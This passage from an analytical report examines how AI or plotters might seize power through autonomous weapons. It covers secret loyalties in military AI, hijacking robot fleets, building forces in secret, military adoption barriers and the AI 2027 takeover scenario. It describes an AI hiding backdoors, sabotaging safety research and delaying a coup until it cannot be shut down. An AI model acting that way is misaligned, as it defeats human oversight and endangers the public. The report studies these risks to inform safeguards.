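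They also recommend that armies buy from several independent AI developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI couldn't affect every weapon. Developers should train their models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. Governments should closely supervise AI-assisted weapons research and use the best hacking tools to protect their own systems before deploying autonomous weapons widely.

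Someone trying to seize power could remove many of these safeguards. The authors reply that most people with such power are probably opportunists, who would take an easy chance but wouldn't spend years creating one. They also argue that contracts are harder to undo because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, a claim the American government tested in 2026.

### Rules on autonomous weapons

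The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but they must be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over ...". Senior officials must review most of them before development and again before use. The deputy defense secretary can waive that review when the military need is urgent, and some human-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks are exempt from it.

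The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does. A commander could satisfy it by judging once, before launch, that an area contained only enemy vehicles. It also doesn't specify how many people must agree, so one officer who sent out 10,000 drones might meet the standard as well as 10,000 pilots who each sent one. The directive was written to prevent accidents and unlawful strikes, and it does little to prevent a coup.

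The policy may change. A presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 2026 to update it, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Bloomberg story carried by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) attributes part of the difficulty to disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. Congress could set limits that the Pentagon can't change by itself. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in mid-2026, but its vote did not make them law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

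#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, ruled out using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons. In February 2026 Hegseth asked the company to drop these limits, and it refused. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the Pentagon insisted that it must be free to put technology it has acquired to any lawful use, and that private vendors shouldn't decide how it operates. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The government had previously used this label only for foreign adversaries, and it can bar military contractors from using a company's products.

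Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The government had claimed that Anthropic could keep secret access to its models after delivery, but Lin found that the company had no such access to models in national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

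On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited tasks that Claude had supposedly refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

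On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case, according to Adevărul's Romanian news report *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

The case is evidence against the idea that contracts can restrain a government. The Pentagon could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could drop the company and make it costly for contractors to use its products. Lin herself said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. One company's refusal therefore restrains the government only if the other suppliers refuse too.

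The Pentagon's worry is still reasonable, because an army that depends on a company's software in battle needs to know that the company won't switch it off. Ukraine faced a similar problem in 2022, when the owner of a satellite network refused its request. A company that could secretly change how military AI behaves would also have the kind of hidden control that Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought fear from secret loyalties. But the majority counted Claude's refusals as evidence of a risk, while Davidson and his co-authors want military AI to refuse unlawful orders. If governments treat every refusal as a defect, suppliers will have a strong reason to train their AI not to refuse.

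#### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN treaty on conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. A group of government experts had until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to agree on the elements of a new international instrument. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia among the opponents. But the Geneva talks work by consensus, so one country can block an agreement that nearly all the others want.

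Even a strict agreement in Geneva would do little about a coup. It would bind only the countries that ratified it, and the treaty covers armed conflict, including civil wars, but not riots and similar unrest inside a country. A president who sent drones against protesters might therefore not violate the agreement, even if doing so broke many other laws.

### Hijacking machines that already exist

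Someone who isn't given control of an army's machines might try to break into them, or into civilian ones. Amodei gives self-driving cars as an example of machines that AI systems could take over. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, covers this risk in the most detail. It warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving an enemy that uses AI. That enemy could be a hostile state, a criminal group or a rogue AI system, using AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

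The argument that an AI could hijack robots depends on the robots sharing software. Someone who finds a flaw common to a whole model of robot could send instructions to all of them without having to break into each one separately. Something like this has happened on a smaller scale. In 2015 two researchers took control of a Jeep on an American highway from miles away, and its maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2025 other researchers reported a flaw in several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree that could let one compromised robot infect others nearby.

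In the worst case that Vermeer and colleagues describe, robots, driverless vehicles and drones attack the fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Driverless cars block the highways so that emergency services can't get through, and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the two ports handle a third of the country's container traffic. Vermeer and colleagues add that repairs could be slow if robots had already taken over much of the repair work, because few trained people would be left to do it and nobody would trust the robots.

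The scenario is a warning and includes no estimate of how likely it is. It assumes that the hijackers have plenty of explosives, which delivery robots don't carry. It ends with destroyed infrastructure and a frightened country, but nobody has taken power. A hijacker would probably get only one such attack before owners started unplugging their robots.

Most of today's robots are unsuitable as an armed force. RAND counts drones, warehouse vehicles and cars as robots, and notes that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. It is most worried about robots that can move freely, use their hands well and carry a computer powerful enough to run advanced AI, but few of these exist yet. Cars are a more serious possibility because many get their software over the air. They could block roads and ram people but couldn't arrest anyone.

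The paper also leaves out robots that a hostile state builds itself and uses in a war. It therefore covers only machines that would turn on their owners, and doesn't assess whether an army of robots could beat another army.

#### Remedies

Vermeer and colleagues think the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings. They recommend giving each robot only the abilities its job requires. A robot that cleans floors doesn't need hands, and one without a powerful computer is less useful to a hijacker. They also suggest that robots get their software only while plugged in at an approved charging station, accept radio signals only from authorised sources, and have a safe way to shut down. They would ban weapons on civilian robots.

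Some of these proposals conflict with each other. A receiver that lets the authorities stop a dangerous robot also gives hijackers another channel to try to use. Makers would also object, because the versatility that makes a general-purpose robot dangerous also makes it valuable. The authors admit that few if any of the broad restrictions have no economic cost. They want regulators to start now, while there are few robots and changing their design is cheap.

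The authors also fear that Beijing could use Chinese-made robots in American homes and factories for spying or sabotage. The American import ban of July 2026 reduces that risk, but a hijacker could still exploit flaws in American robots.

#### What AI hacking can do so far

Amodei writes that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened on a large scale, including for state espionage, and expects them to become the main kind of cyberattack. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. The attackers wanted information, and stealing files from an office network falls far short of commanding the weapons of an army that expects attacks. Defenders can also use AI to find their own weaknesses first. Amodei thinks that defenders have a better chance of keeping up with attackers in hacking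 than in biology.

Davidson and his co-authors write in *AI-enabled coups* that armies are already vulnerable to hacking but don't yet have enough autonomous weapons for a hacker to stage a coup with them. They expect the danger to grow if one AI company designs most military systems, because its AI might put the same code, and the same flaws, in all of them.

Switching machines off is easier than taking them over. On the morning of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including some that the Ukrainian military used. Ukraine kept fighting, partly because Starlink replaced the lost connections. Plotters who needed only a few hours of disruption and had their own loyal troops or drones might gain more from such an attack than Russia did.

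#### Why small drones are hard to seize

The drones that armies use in the greatest numbers are among the hardest machines to hijack. The Russian Molniya in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna for receiving new commands, and a fiber-optic drone receives commands only through its cable. Most FPV drones sit in boxes with their batteries disconnected until launch and then fly for only minutes, so a hijacker would have little time to take over each one.

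Ukraine uses so many kinds of drone that fitting AI software to them is slow, and this variety would also hinder a hijacker. Uniform fleets are easier to manage but also easier to attack. The American project may avoid some of this weakness, because its leaders want regional commanders to choose their own mix of machines, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They give military reasons for this, but a varied mix would also make any single flaw less useful to a hijacker.

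A hijacker would do better to attack something the drones share before they fly, such as the factory that loads software onto guidance modules, the computers where officers plan missions, or a command vehicle like the one in China's Atlas system. Even then, a hidden instruction could take effect only after somebody had armed and launched the drone. If a drone without a link has been given the wrong target, its owners cannot call it back.

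### Building a force in secret

An AI or a group of plotters could make their own weapons instead of being given control of existing ones or hacking them. *AI-enabled coups* describes this as a rapid, secret build-out. The authors concede that building a serious force today is slow and hard to hide, because it takes many people, who might report it. They expect that to change once AI can design weapons and robots can make them. In their example, an AI company has built factories and general-purpose robots for ordinary business. When the government tries to break the company up, its chief executive has the robots produce an army of tiny drones.

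The example depends on robots that nobody has yet, so for now the plotters would need people. Suppose each person who knows about the plan has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is 22% with 25 people, 63% with 100, and 92% with 250, the number who could assemble 100,000 FPVs in a year. People's decisions wouldn't really be independent, as the calculation assumes, because conspirators pick friends and watch each other. But it shows why a plot can't grow much in secret unless most of the workers don't know what they are working for.

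People can help an attack without knowing it, as the truck drivers in Operation Spiderweb did. An AI could hire such people through ordinary companies and contracts. Some jobs are harder to disguise, since anyone who fits an explosive charge knows they are making a weapon. Launch crews would know too, though possibly not until the last day.

Launching the drones would take hundreds or thousands of people. To send 10,000 drones against a capital in one day, the plotters would need about 6,000 people at Ukrainian staffing levels. If they copied Atlas, with 48 drones on each launch vehicle and one command vehicle for every two launchers, they would need about 210 launchers and 105 command vehicles. At three people per vehicle, that is about 950 people. Even the smaller force would be the size of a battalion and would have to hide several hundred unusual trucks.

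Money would be a smaller problem for a large company than for an AI acting alone. According to Adevărul, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when its shares began trading in November 2026. That is at least eight times the cost of 10 million FPV drones at Ukrainian prices. But a listed company has auditors and shareholders, and private companies can't legally stockpile armed drones. Amodei suggests that AI companies publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware. An AI acting without its company's knowledge would have to earn or steal the money, then find someone to hold the bank account and sign for the factory. Karnofsky thinks AIs could do this through human allies who rent servers and run trading businesses for them.

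A company with a defence contract could make drones openly and hide only whom they obeyed. Karnofsky raises this possibility when he suggests that AIs could work with people, some of them unwitting, to make large numbers of robots with back doors. The government would then pay for the machines, supply the explosives and train the crews. This probably requires fewer conspirators than any other way to get a large force, and it shows why back doors in software matter more than secret factories. The plotters would still face the safeguards for handover, since independent auditors would have a chance to find the back door.

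### Other armies have drones and AI too

An AI with 100,000 drones would be a serious threat to a country without defences, but Ukraine has spent years learning to stop Russian drones. Human armies would also have AI to plan their defence, find hidden workshops and look for flaws in their own software. If many companies and governments have similar AI, it is hard to see how one system could defeat all the rest.

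Karnofsky accepts this as a reasonable objection to many frightening stories about AI and military technology, but he argues that it fails if AI systems share aims that differ from ours and are willing to coordinate against us. The AIs that people were counting on for defence would then be on the other side, and the outcome would depend on the total numbers and resources of AIs and humans.

The reply is logically valid, but it assumes most of what is in dispute. Karnofsky acknowledges that he is imagining AI systems that consistently work together to overthrow humanity, and he leaves why they would do so for later essays. AI systems might cooperate because companies train their models with similar methods on much of the same text, and models increasingly help to build their successors. But two AI systems that each sought power for itself would have conflicting aims, and either might gain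 more by exposing the other to the authorities, which would remove a competitor and earn people's trust.

People also come out ahead for now on his test of numbers and resources. AIs may soon outnumber human office workers, but people own the factories, power stations and weapons. A hundred million more copies of an AI would improve its plans but would not give it any more drones. This part of the reply becomes stronger only as companies and armies put AI in charge of more machines.

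Amodei also doubts that the balance will last, but for a different reason. He agrees that countries could answer drones with drones, but only if their AI were about as good as the attacker's. Since each generation of AI helps to build the next, a country that got ahead might keep pulling further ahead. He isn't sure that nuclear weapons would deter such a country, because it might find ways to disable them, or take over through surveillance and propaganda without giving its enemies a clear moment to respond. He adds that even if several powers did balance each other, each could still use its drones against its own people.

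A coup depends mostly on the balance of force inside the country, especially near the capital, because foreign armies rarely intervene to save another country's constitution. A president who already controls the army's drones faces very little armed opposition, and police forces have few defences against drones.

The objection is therefore strong against an AI that builds its own weapons, because the AI would start with nothing against armies that already have factories. It is weaker against hijacking, which could disable a defender's machines when they were needed. It works against handover only if the army's systems are independent of each other. If one company's model flew the drones, ran the air defences and checked both for tampering, buying more drones and air defences would not make the army any safer from that model. Karnofsky's reply is right about such an army but unproven for one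 that buys from several suppliers and has people check their work.

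## How soon a force could operate without people

An army would have to put AI in charge of many more of its weapons before an AI could use them to seize power. Armies usually change slowly. The US Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test, as Steckler notes in his August 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington. He asks what slows the American military's use of AI and which obstacles would remain in a major war. His main example is autonomous drones, which he considers among the hardest kinds of AI to adopt.

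### Eight barriers to military AI

Steckler groups the obstacles into eight barriers. The last column of the table shows what he thinks would happen to each in a total war against an enemy as strong as China.

| Barrier | American example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Object recognition works worse on a drone's small computer than in the laboratory | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
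| Cultural | The Army kept pairing helicopters with an outdated drone for a decade | Officers cling to old methods at first, then give way |
| Bureaucratic | Replicator had no budget of its own | Mostly disappears |
| Political | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone | Among the first to go |
| Industrial | Makers of uncrewed ships compete with data centers for the same engines | Output rises, but high wages and missing parts remain |
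| Testing | An uncrewed helicopter waited years for clearance | Tests get shorter, but commanders still insist on some reliability |
| Integration | A warship captain put off an AI update during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen | Still takes months or years |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Some steps get faster, but people still approve the use of force |

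The Army's experience with helicopters shows how the cultural barrier can slow both the adoption of a good idea and the end of a bad version of it. In 2006 a task force in Iraq paired drones with Apache attack helicopters, and its brigade commander said this raised the share of successful missions from 80% to as much as 95%. From 2014 the Army assigned Shadow drones to Apache squadrons, but the Shadow was an aging scout that took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather the Apaches could handle. Units began leaving their Shadows behind when they went to war. The Army kept the program until 2025, and Steckler's squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to it.

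Testing can take much longer than design. The Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, flew about a year after Northrop Grumman won the contract in 2012, but the Navy couldn't use it in operations until 2019. Better design software might have saved part of the first year but little of the next six.

Steckler doesn't want all eight barriers removed. He would keep testing and human oversight, partly because he thinks soldiers won't use machines they distrust. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74%. If Steckler is right about trust, the cut could slow the adoption of AI.

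### What a total war would change

Political resistance to automating the force would probably give way first. Within weeks of Pearl Harbor, the US government set up a War Production Board with broad power over industry. Officers' habits would take longer to change. Even in Ukraine, senior leaders at first doubted FPV and fiber-optic drones because they seemed low-tech, and changed their minds only when frontline units needed them.

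Factories and training would take longer still. Steckler expects American shortages of rare earths, batteries and simple chips to persist however urgently the country tries to end them. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighter jets to Ukraine, and Ukrainian pilots soon began training. The first jets arrived in August 2024 and took several more months to have much effect, even though the F-16 was a proven aircraft and Ukraine was fighting for its survival. Rushing can also make weapons unreliable. In the Second World War the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before it had finished testing it, and lost more B-29s to engine trouble than to enemy fire.

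Steckler finds it hard to foresee commanders losing their authority over the use of force any time soon, or armies no longer needing soldiers to launch, monitor and maintain their machines. He acknowledges that this could change in a much larger and faster war with most soldiers out of the line of fire.

The barriers that a war would remove are mostly disagreements between people, such as a committee that won't release money or officers who don't trust a new weapon. Those disagreements also make it harder to hand an army's weapons to an AI or to one leader. A major war would therefore weaken that protection long before machines could operate without workers. An AI or a group of plotters building its own force wouldn't have to deal with Congress or army culture, but it would still have to overcome the technical and industrial barriers, and do so in secret.

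### How far the American case carries over

Ukraine is a good test of Steckler's predictions because it has been fighting a war for survival since 2022. The two-week drone approvals show that the institutional barriers have largely fallen, as he would expect. Drones have become far more numerous in nearly five years of war, but they still need operators, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is recruiting more. Steckler attributes this to people still outperforming the autonomous systems available. Alvaro (2026) reports in *‘Evolution, not revolution’* that Molloy's study of the war reached a similar conclusion in March 2026.

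Other countries might not adapt as fast as Ukraine did. Ukraine has cheap labor and parts, and its factories are close to the front, while American forces would probably fight across an ocean.

Russia also has cheap labor and Chinese parts, and faces less resistance from its parliament or public than Western governments do, but these advantages haven't given it a clear lead. Oleksandr Kovalenko, a Ukrainian military analyst quoted by the Ukrainian news agency UNN in *Without GPS and constant communication*, says Russia is perhaps one or two steps behind Ukraine in some areas of drone technology. He adds that Russia has more air defences, which makes it harder for Ukraine to benefit from its technical lead. If he is right, technical problems can still hold back a government that faces little political resistance.

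China, unlike the United States, already makes most of the parts. Steckler warns that it has also invested in ways to spread technology through its army, which the Americans struggle to do. Testing and data may be harder for China because its army has no recent battlefield footage comparable to Ukraine's. The Communist Party also insists on close control of the army, so it might hesitate to let software make decisions, but this is a guess. Steckler's paper is about the American military and covers little of the resistance there might be inside the Chinese one.

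### Forecasts about autonomous weapons

In October 2024, Re: Russia (2024), a website that publishes analysis of Russia, cited experts who thought Ukraine could make a decisive leap in AI-driven drone warfare within one to two years. The website expected a true revolution once AI could control swarms of hundreds or thousands of drones. Two years later, guidance software is common, but the groups of Ukrainian drones that divide up tasks usually have three to eight members. AI has become more important, as the experts predicted, but more slowly than they expected.

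*Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality*, an AFP report in the Kyiv Post, puts drone swarms "a few years" away. Its Ukrainian military and industry sources envision a few operators launching dozens or hundreds of attack drones at once, though some sources are more cautious about the date.

An expert interviewed by UNN in 2026 doesn't expect drone operators to disappear in the short or even medium term. A drone that flies 200 kilometers by itself might develop a fault on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians. The expert also describes drones that find and identify targets on their own once an operator has guided them to the area, so self-targeting drones could become common without replacing operators.

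Iryna Terekh, who runs Fire Point, a Ukrainian maker of long-range drones and missiles, told UNN that the final decision should stay with a person. Her company uses software for navigation and target recognition, but for now a person takes part in the final approach. Her view is partly about what armies should do, and they may not follow it. McAuliffe thinks the incentives favor leaving the decision to machines, and fears that the fighting will push human targeting aside.

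General Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, made a much broader forecast in July 2024. He said that machines would make up a third of the American military in the coming decade and that the number of people would fall, according to The Jerusalem Post's *One-third robots*. How big a change this would be depends on what is counted. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops, so 650,000 machines would be a third of the combined total. The Pentagon wants to buy more than 200,000 small drones by 2027, so disposable drones could reach that number well before 2034 without replacing many soldiers. Machines doing a third of the military's work would be a far bigger change. Ukraine's Third Army Corps set itself a goal of that kind, but only for its frontline troops.

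### The AI 2027 timetable

The fastest detailed timetable for robots is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025. One of them, Eli Lifland, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. Any particular detail could still be unlikely.

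An AI takes over in one of the scenario's two endings. By December 2027 the AI is far better than people at AI research and could plausibly attempt a coup, but it waits because people could probably still switch it off. In 2028 AI systems in the United States and China each persuade their own country's army that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both countries create special economic zones, where AI plans the factories and most regulations don't apply. People build the factories, following the AI's instructions on phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new factories make equipment for more factories.

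In the race ending of AI 2027, special economic zones produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In late 2029 large numbers of drones leave the zones, mainly to speed up manufacturing. By mid-2030 the robot economy no longer needs people, and the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and uses drones to kill the few survivors.

Armed drones do little of the killing in this story. The robots matter because they keep the power and the factories running afterwards, so the AI can survive without people. Two armies ask for the weapons and then hand them over to the AI, and well-paid human workers build the first factories.

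The million robots a month in *AI 2027* would be a huge jump from current production. By most counts, companies shipped at most about 4,000 humanoids a month in the first half of 2026. The scenario's robots need not be humanoid, but factories install only about 50,000 industrial arms a month. Denain and Rivière think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year in three years, while *AI 2027* reaches 12 million a year in about one. They assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the factories, so the scenario depends on a superintelligent manager doing much better.

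Present trends suggest a later date. If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would pass 12 million a year around 2030. If it doubled only once a year from about 50,000 in 2026, it would reach that level in 2034.

Some critics think the scenario focuses on the wrong kind of robot. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes that billions of humans can already work and follow instructions quite well. It expects most robots in an automated economy to have non-human shapes, such as four legs ending in wheels. *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a rival scenario from November 2025, describes slower progress, with household robots not matching the reliability and popularity of Waymo's 2025 taxis until between 2028 and 2030. It also puts China five times ahead in robots.

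#### The authors' revisions

Kokotajlo's dates have moved in both directions. By the time he published the scenario, his median for the start of the rapid phase had moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He still thought 2027 was the most likely single year. He later wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*.

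His group then began to forecast a more precise milestone, the automated coder. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. A second update later in 2026 moved the group's dates slightly earlier again.

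These revisions concern software, and robots could be delayed by more or less time. In the scenario, AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027. If that slipped about 15 months to mid-2028, and everything after it slipped equally, the zones would be making a million robots a month in early 2030 and the takeover would come in autumn 2031. An expert quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gives a different reason for delay, the "enormous inertia in the real world". That inertia would affect factories more than software.

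### Could advanced AI remove the barriers itself?

The barriers Steckler describes are the ones today's people and software face. Someone who expects superintelligent AI could reply that it would do the missing research, plan the factories and persuade the officials, and so overcome these barriers quickly with or without a war.

Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, makes this case in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He expects a superintelligent AI to need money, government support and factories, and to get all of them. Investors would compete to fund it, and no government would want to fall behind a rival that was automating faster. For the factories, AI companies could buy carmakers. He cites Willow Run, the bomber plant that Ford built for the American government during the Second World War. Three years after the government's request, it was finishing a bomber every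 hour. The scenario assumes that if 1940s officials could manage such a shift in three years, superintelligence could do it in one. Alexander says he is sceptical of this step.

Ford's Willow Run bomber plant supports part of the argument. It built its first bombers in 1942 but didn't reach full speed until 1944, partly because Ford was short of trained workers and the Army kept changing the design. Better planning and training could have saved some of that time. But Ford was copying another company's bomber and could draw on its own suppliers and staff, so an AI that wanted to build a wholly new kind of robot would start with less.

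How much time an AI could save depends on which steps take longest. Suppose a new weapon takes 48 months, with 18 for design and software, 12 for approvals and contracts, and 18 to build the factory. Doing the design ten times as fast cuts the total to about 32 months, and doing it 100 times as fast saves less than two months more. If a war also reduced approvals to one month, the total with the tenfold speedup would fall to about 21 months. Converting a car plant in eight months, instead of building a new factory, would reduce it to about 11. In this example, once design is ten times as fast, quicker approvals and an existing plant save more time than even faster design would.

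#### What faster research would shorten

Software would probably improve fastest. A team that trains a better vision model can copy it to every drone with a suitable computer. AI could also plan routes and launches, coordinate large groups of drones and find mistakes in designs before anyone builds them. Many of the remaining technical problems in drones are software problems, although batteries and processors limit what the software can do.

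Faster research could also help with some shortages. If an AI designed a good motor without rare earth magnets, drone makers wouldn't need a new magnet plant, but someone would still have to build the factory for the new motor.

#### What it would shorten less

Construction takes time even with a perfect plan, because machine tools have to arrive and concrete has to set. Ordinary engineers would need six to nine months to build a robot factory in China. An AI might do it faster, but not in a week. New mines often take more than ten years from discovery to production. Much of that time goes to finance and permits, which a determined government could speed up, but some goes to drilling, digging and building roads. *The Industrial Explosion* similarly argues that industrial growth would start after rapid progress in AI research and be slower at first.

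Combat testing is hard to speed up because the enemy reacts. A simulation can include only the jammers and disguises that its designers know about, and the other side will keep inventing new ones. An AI preparing in peacetime would have to learn from somebody else's war. Drone companies backed by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, have flown thousands of missions in Ukraine, and an AI company could sell its software to an army at war and collect the results.

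Nobody knows how well an AI could persuade officials. Alexander argues that no law of nature caps charisma at the level of the best human politicians, which is plausible but doesn't show that an AI would get whatever it asked for. The scenario suggests that people's decisions could matter a lot. After its AI is caught sabotaging safety research, a committee votes on whether to keep using it. In one ending the committee votes 6 to 4 to continue and the AI takes over, while in the other it votes 6 to 4 to slow down and people shut the AI down. A change in two votes might therefore have kept the robot factories out of that AI's control.

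An AI that wanted to act quickly would do best to hire people, as in *AI 2027*. It would then depend on them until robots could do their jobs, and Cotra's and Lee's estimates of when that will be possible are decades apart.

### The five functions and their dates

The table shows what machines can do in late 2026 and when they might operate without people. Entries marked with an asterisk are inferred from the evidence, and the rest come from sources. The inferred dates assume that AI keeps improving steadily. A sudden jump in AI research would probably bring forward the dates for striking and command more than the others, because those functions depend more on software.

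| Function | What machines do now | What people still do | What must change | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and striking targets | Navigate, recognise vehicles and steer the final approach; a few probably choose targets | Plan attacks and usually choose the target | Cheap onboard software has to tell targets from decoys and civilians | Isolated cases since 2025; swarms in "a few years" (Kyiv Post); most strikes without a person choosing the target by the early 2030s* |
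| Crewing and command | Let one pilot fly about five drones; help process 5,000 targets a day | Load, arm and launch drones; set aims and approve strikes | Launchers have to reload themselves*; commanders have to give up approval | Launch crews mostly gone in the 2030s*; machines directing whole armies in several decades (Scharre) |
| Holding territory | Carry supplies, watch open ground and attack known positions | Occupy positions, search buildings and police towns | Robots need better hands and judgement, and a hostile country would need hundreds of thousands of them* | Household robots as reliable as 2025's driverless taxis in 2028 to 2030 (*A 2032 Takeoff Story*); policing a hostile country in the late 2030s or later* |
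| Manufacture | Make many parts and place electronic components | Assemble drones, run and repair plants, and work in mines | Robots have to do varied work, and countries other than China need magnet plants | A million robots a month by the end of 2028 (*AI 2027*), or between 2030 and 2034 on present trends* |
| Supply and repair | Make about 1,000 supply trips a day in Ukraine, mostly under remote control | Drive, charge and fix the machines; repair power lines and servers | Robots have to repair each other and maintain power and chip plants | Self-sufficiency by 2030 (*AI 2027*), probably by about 2036 (Cotra) or around 2076 (Lee) |
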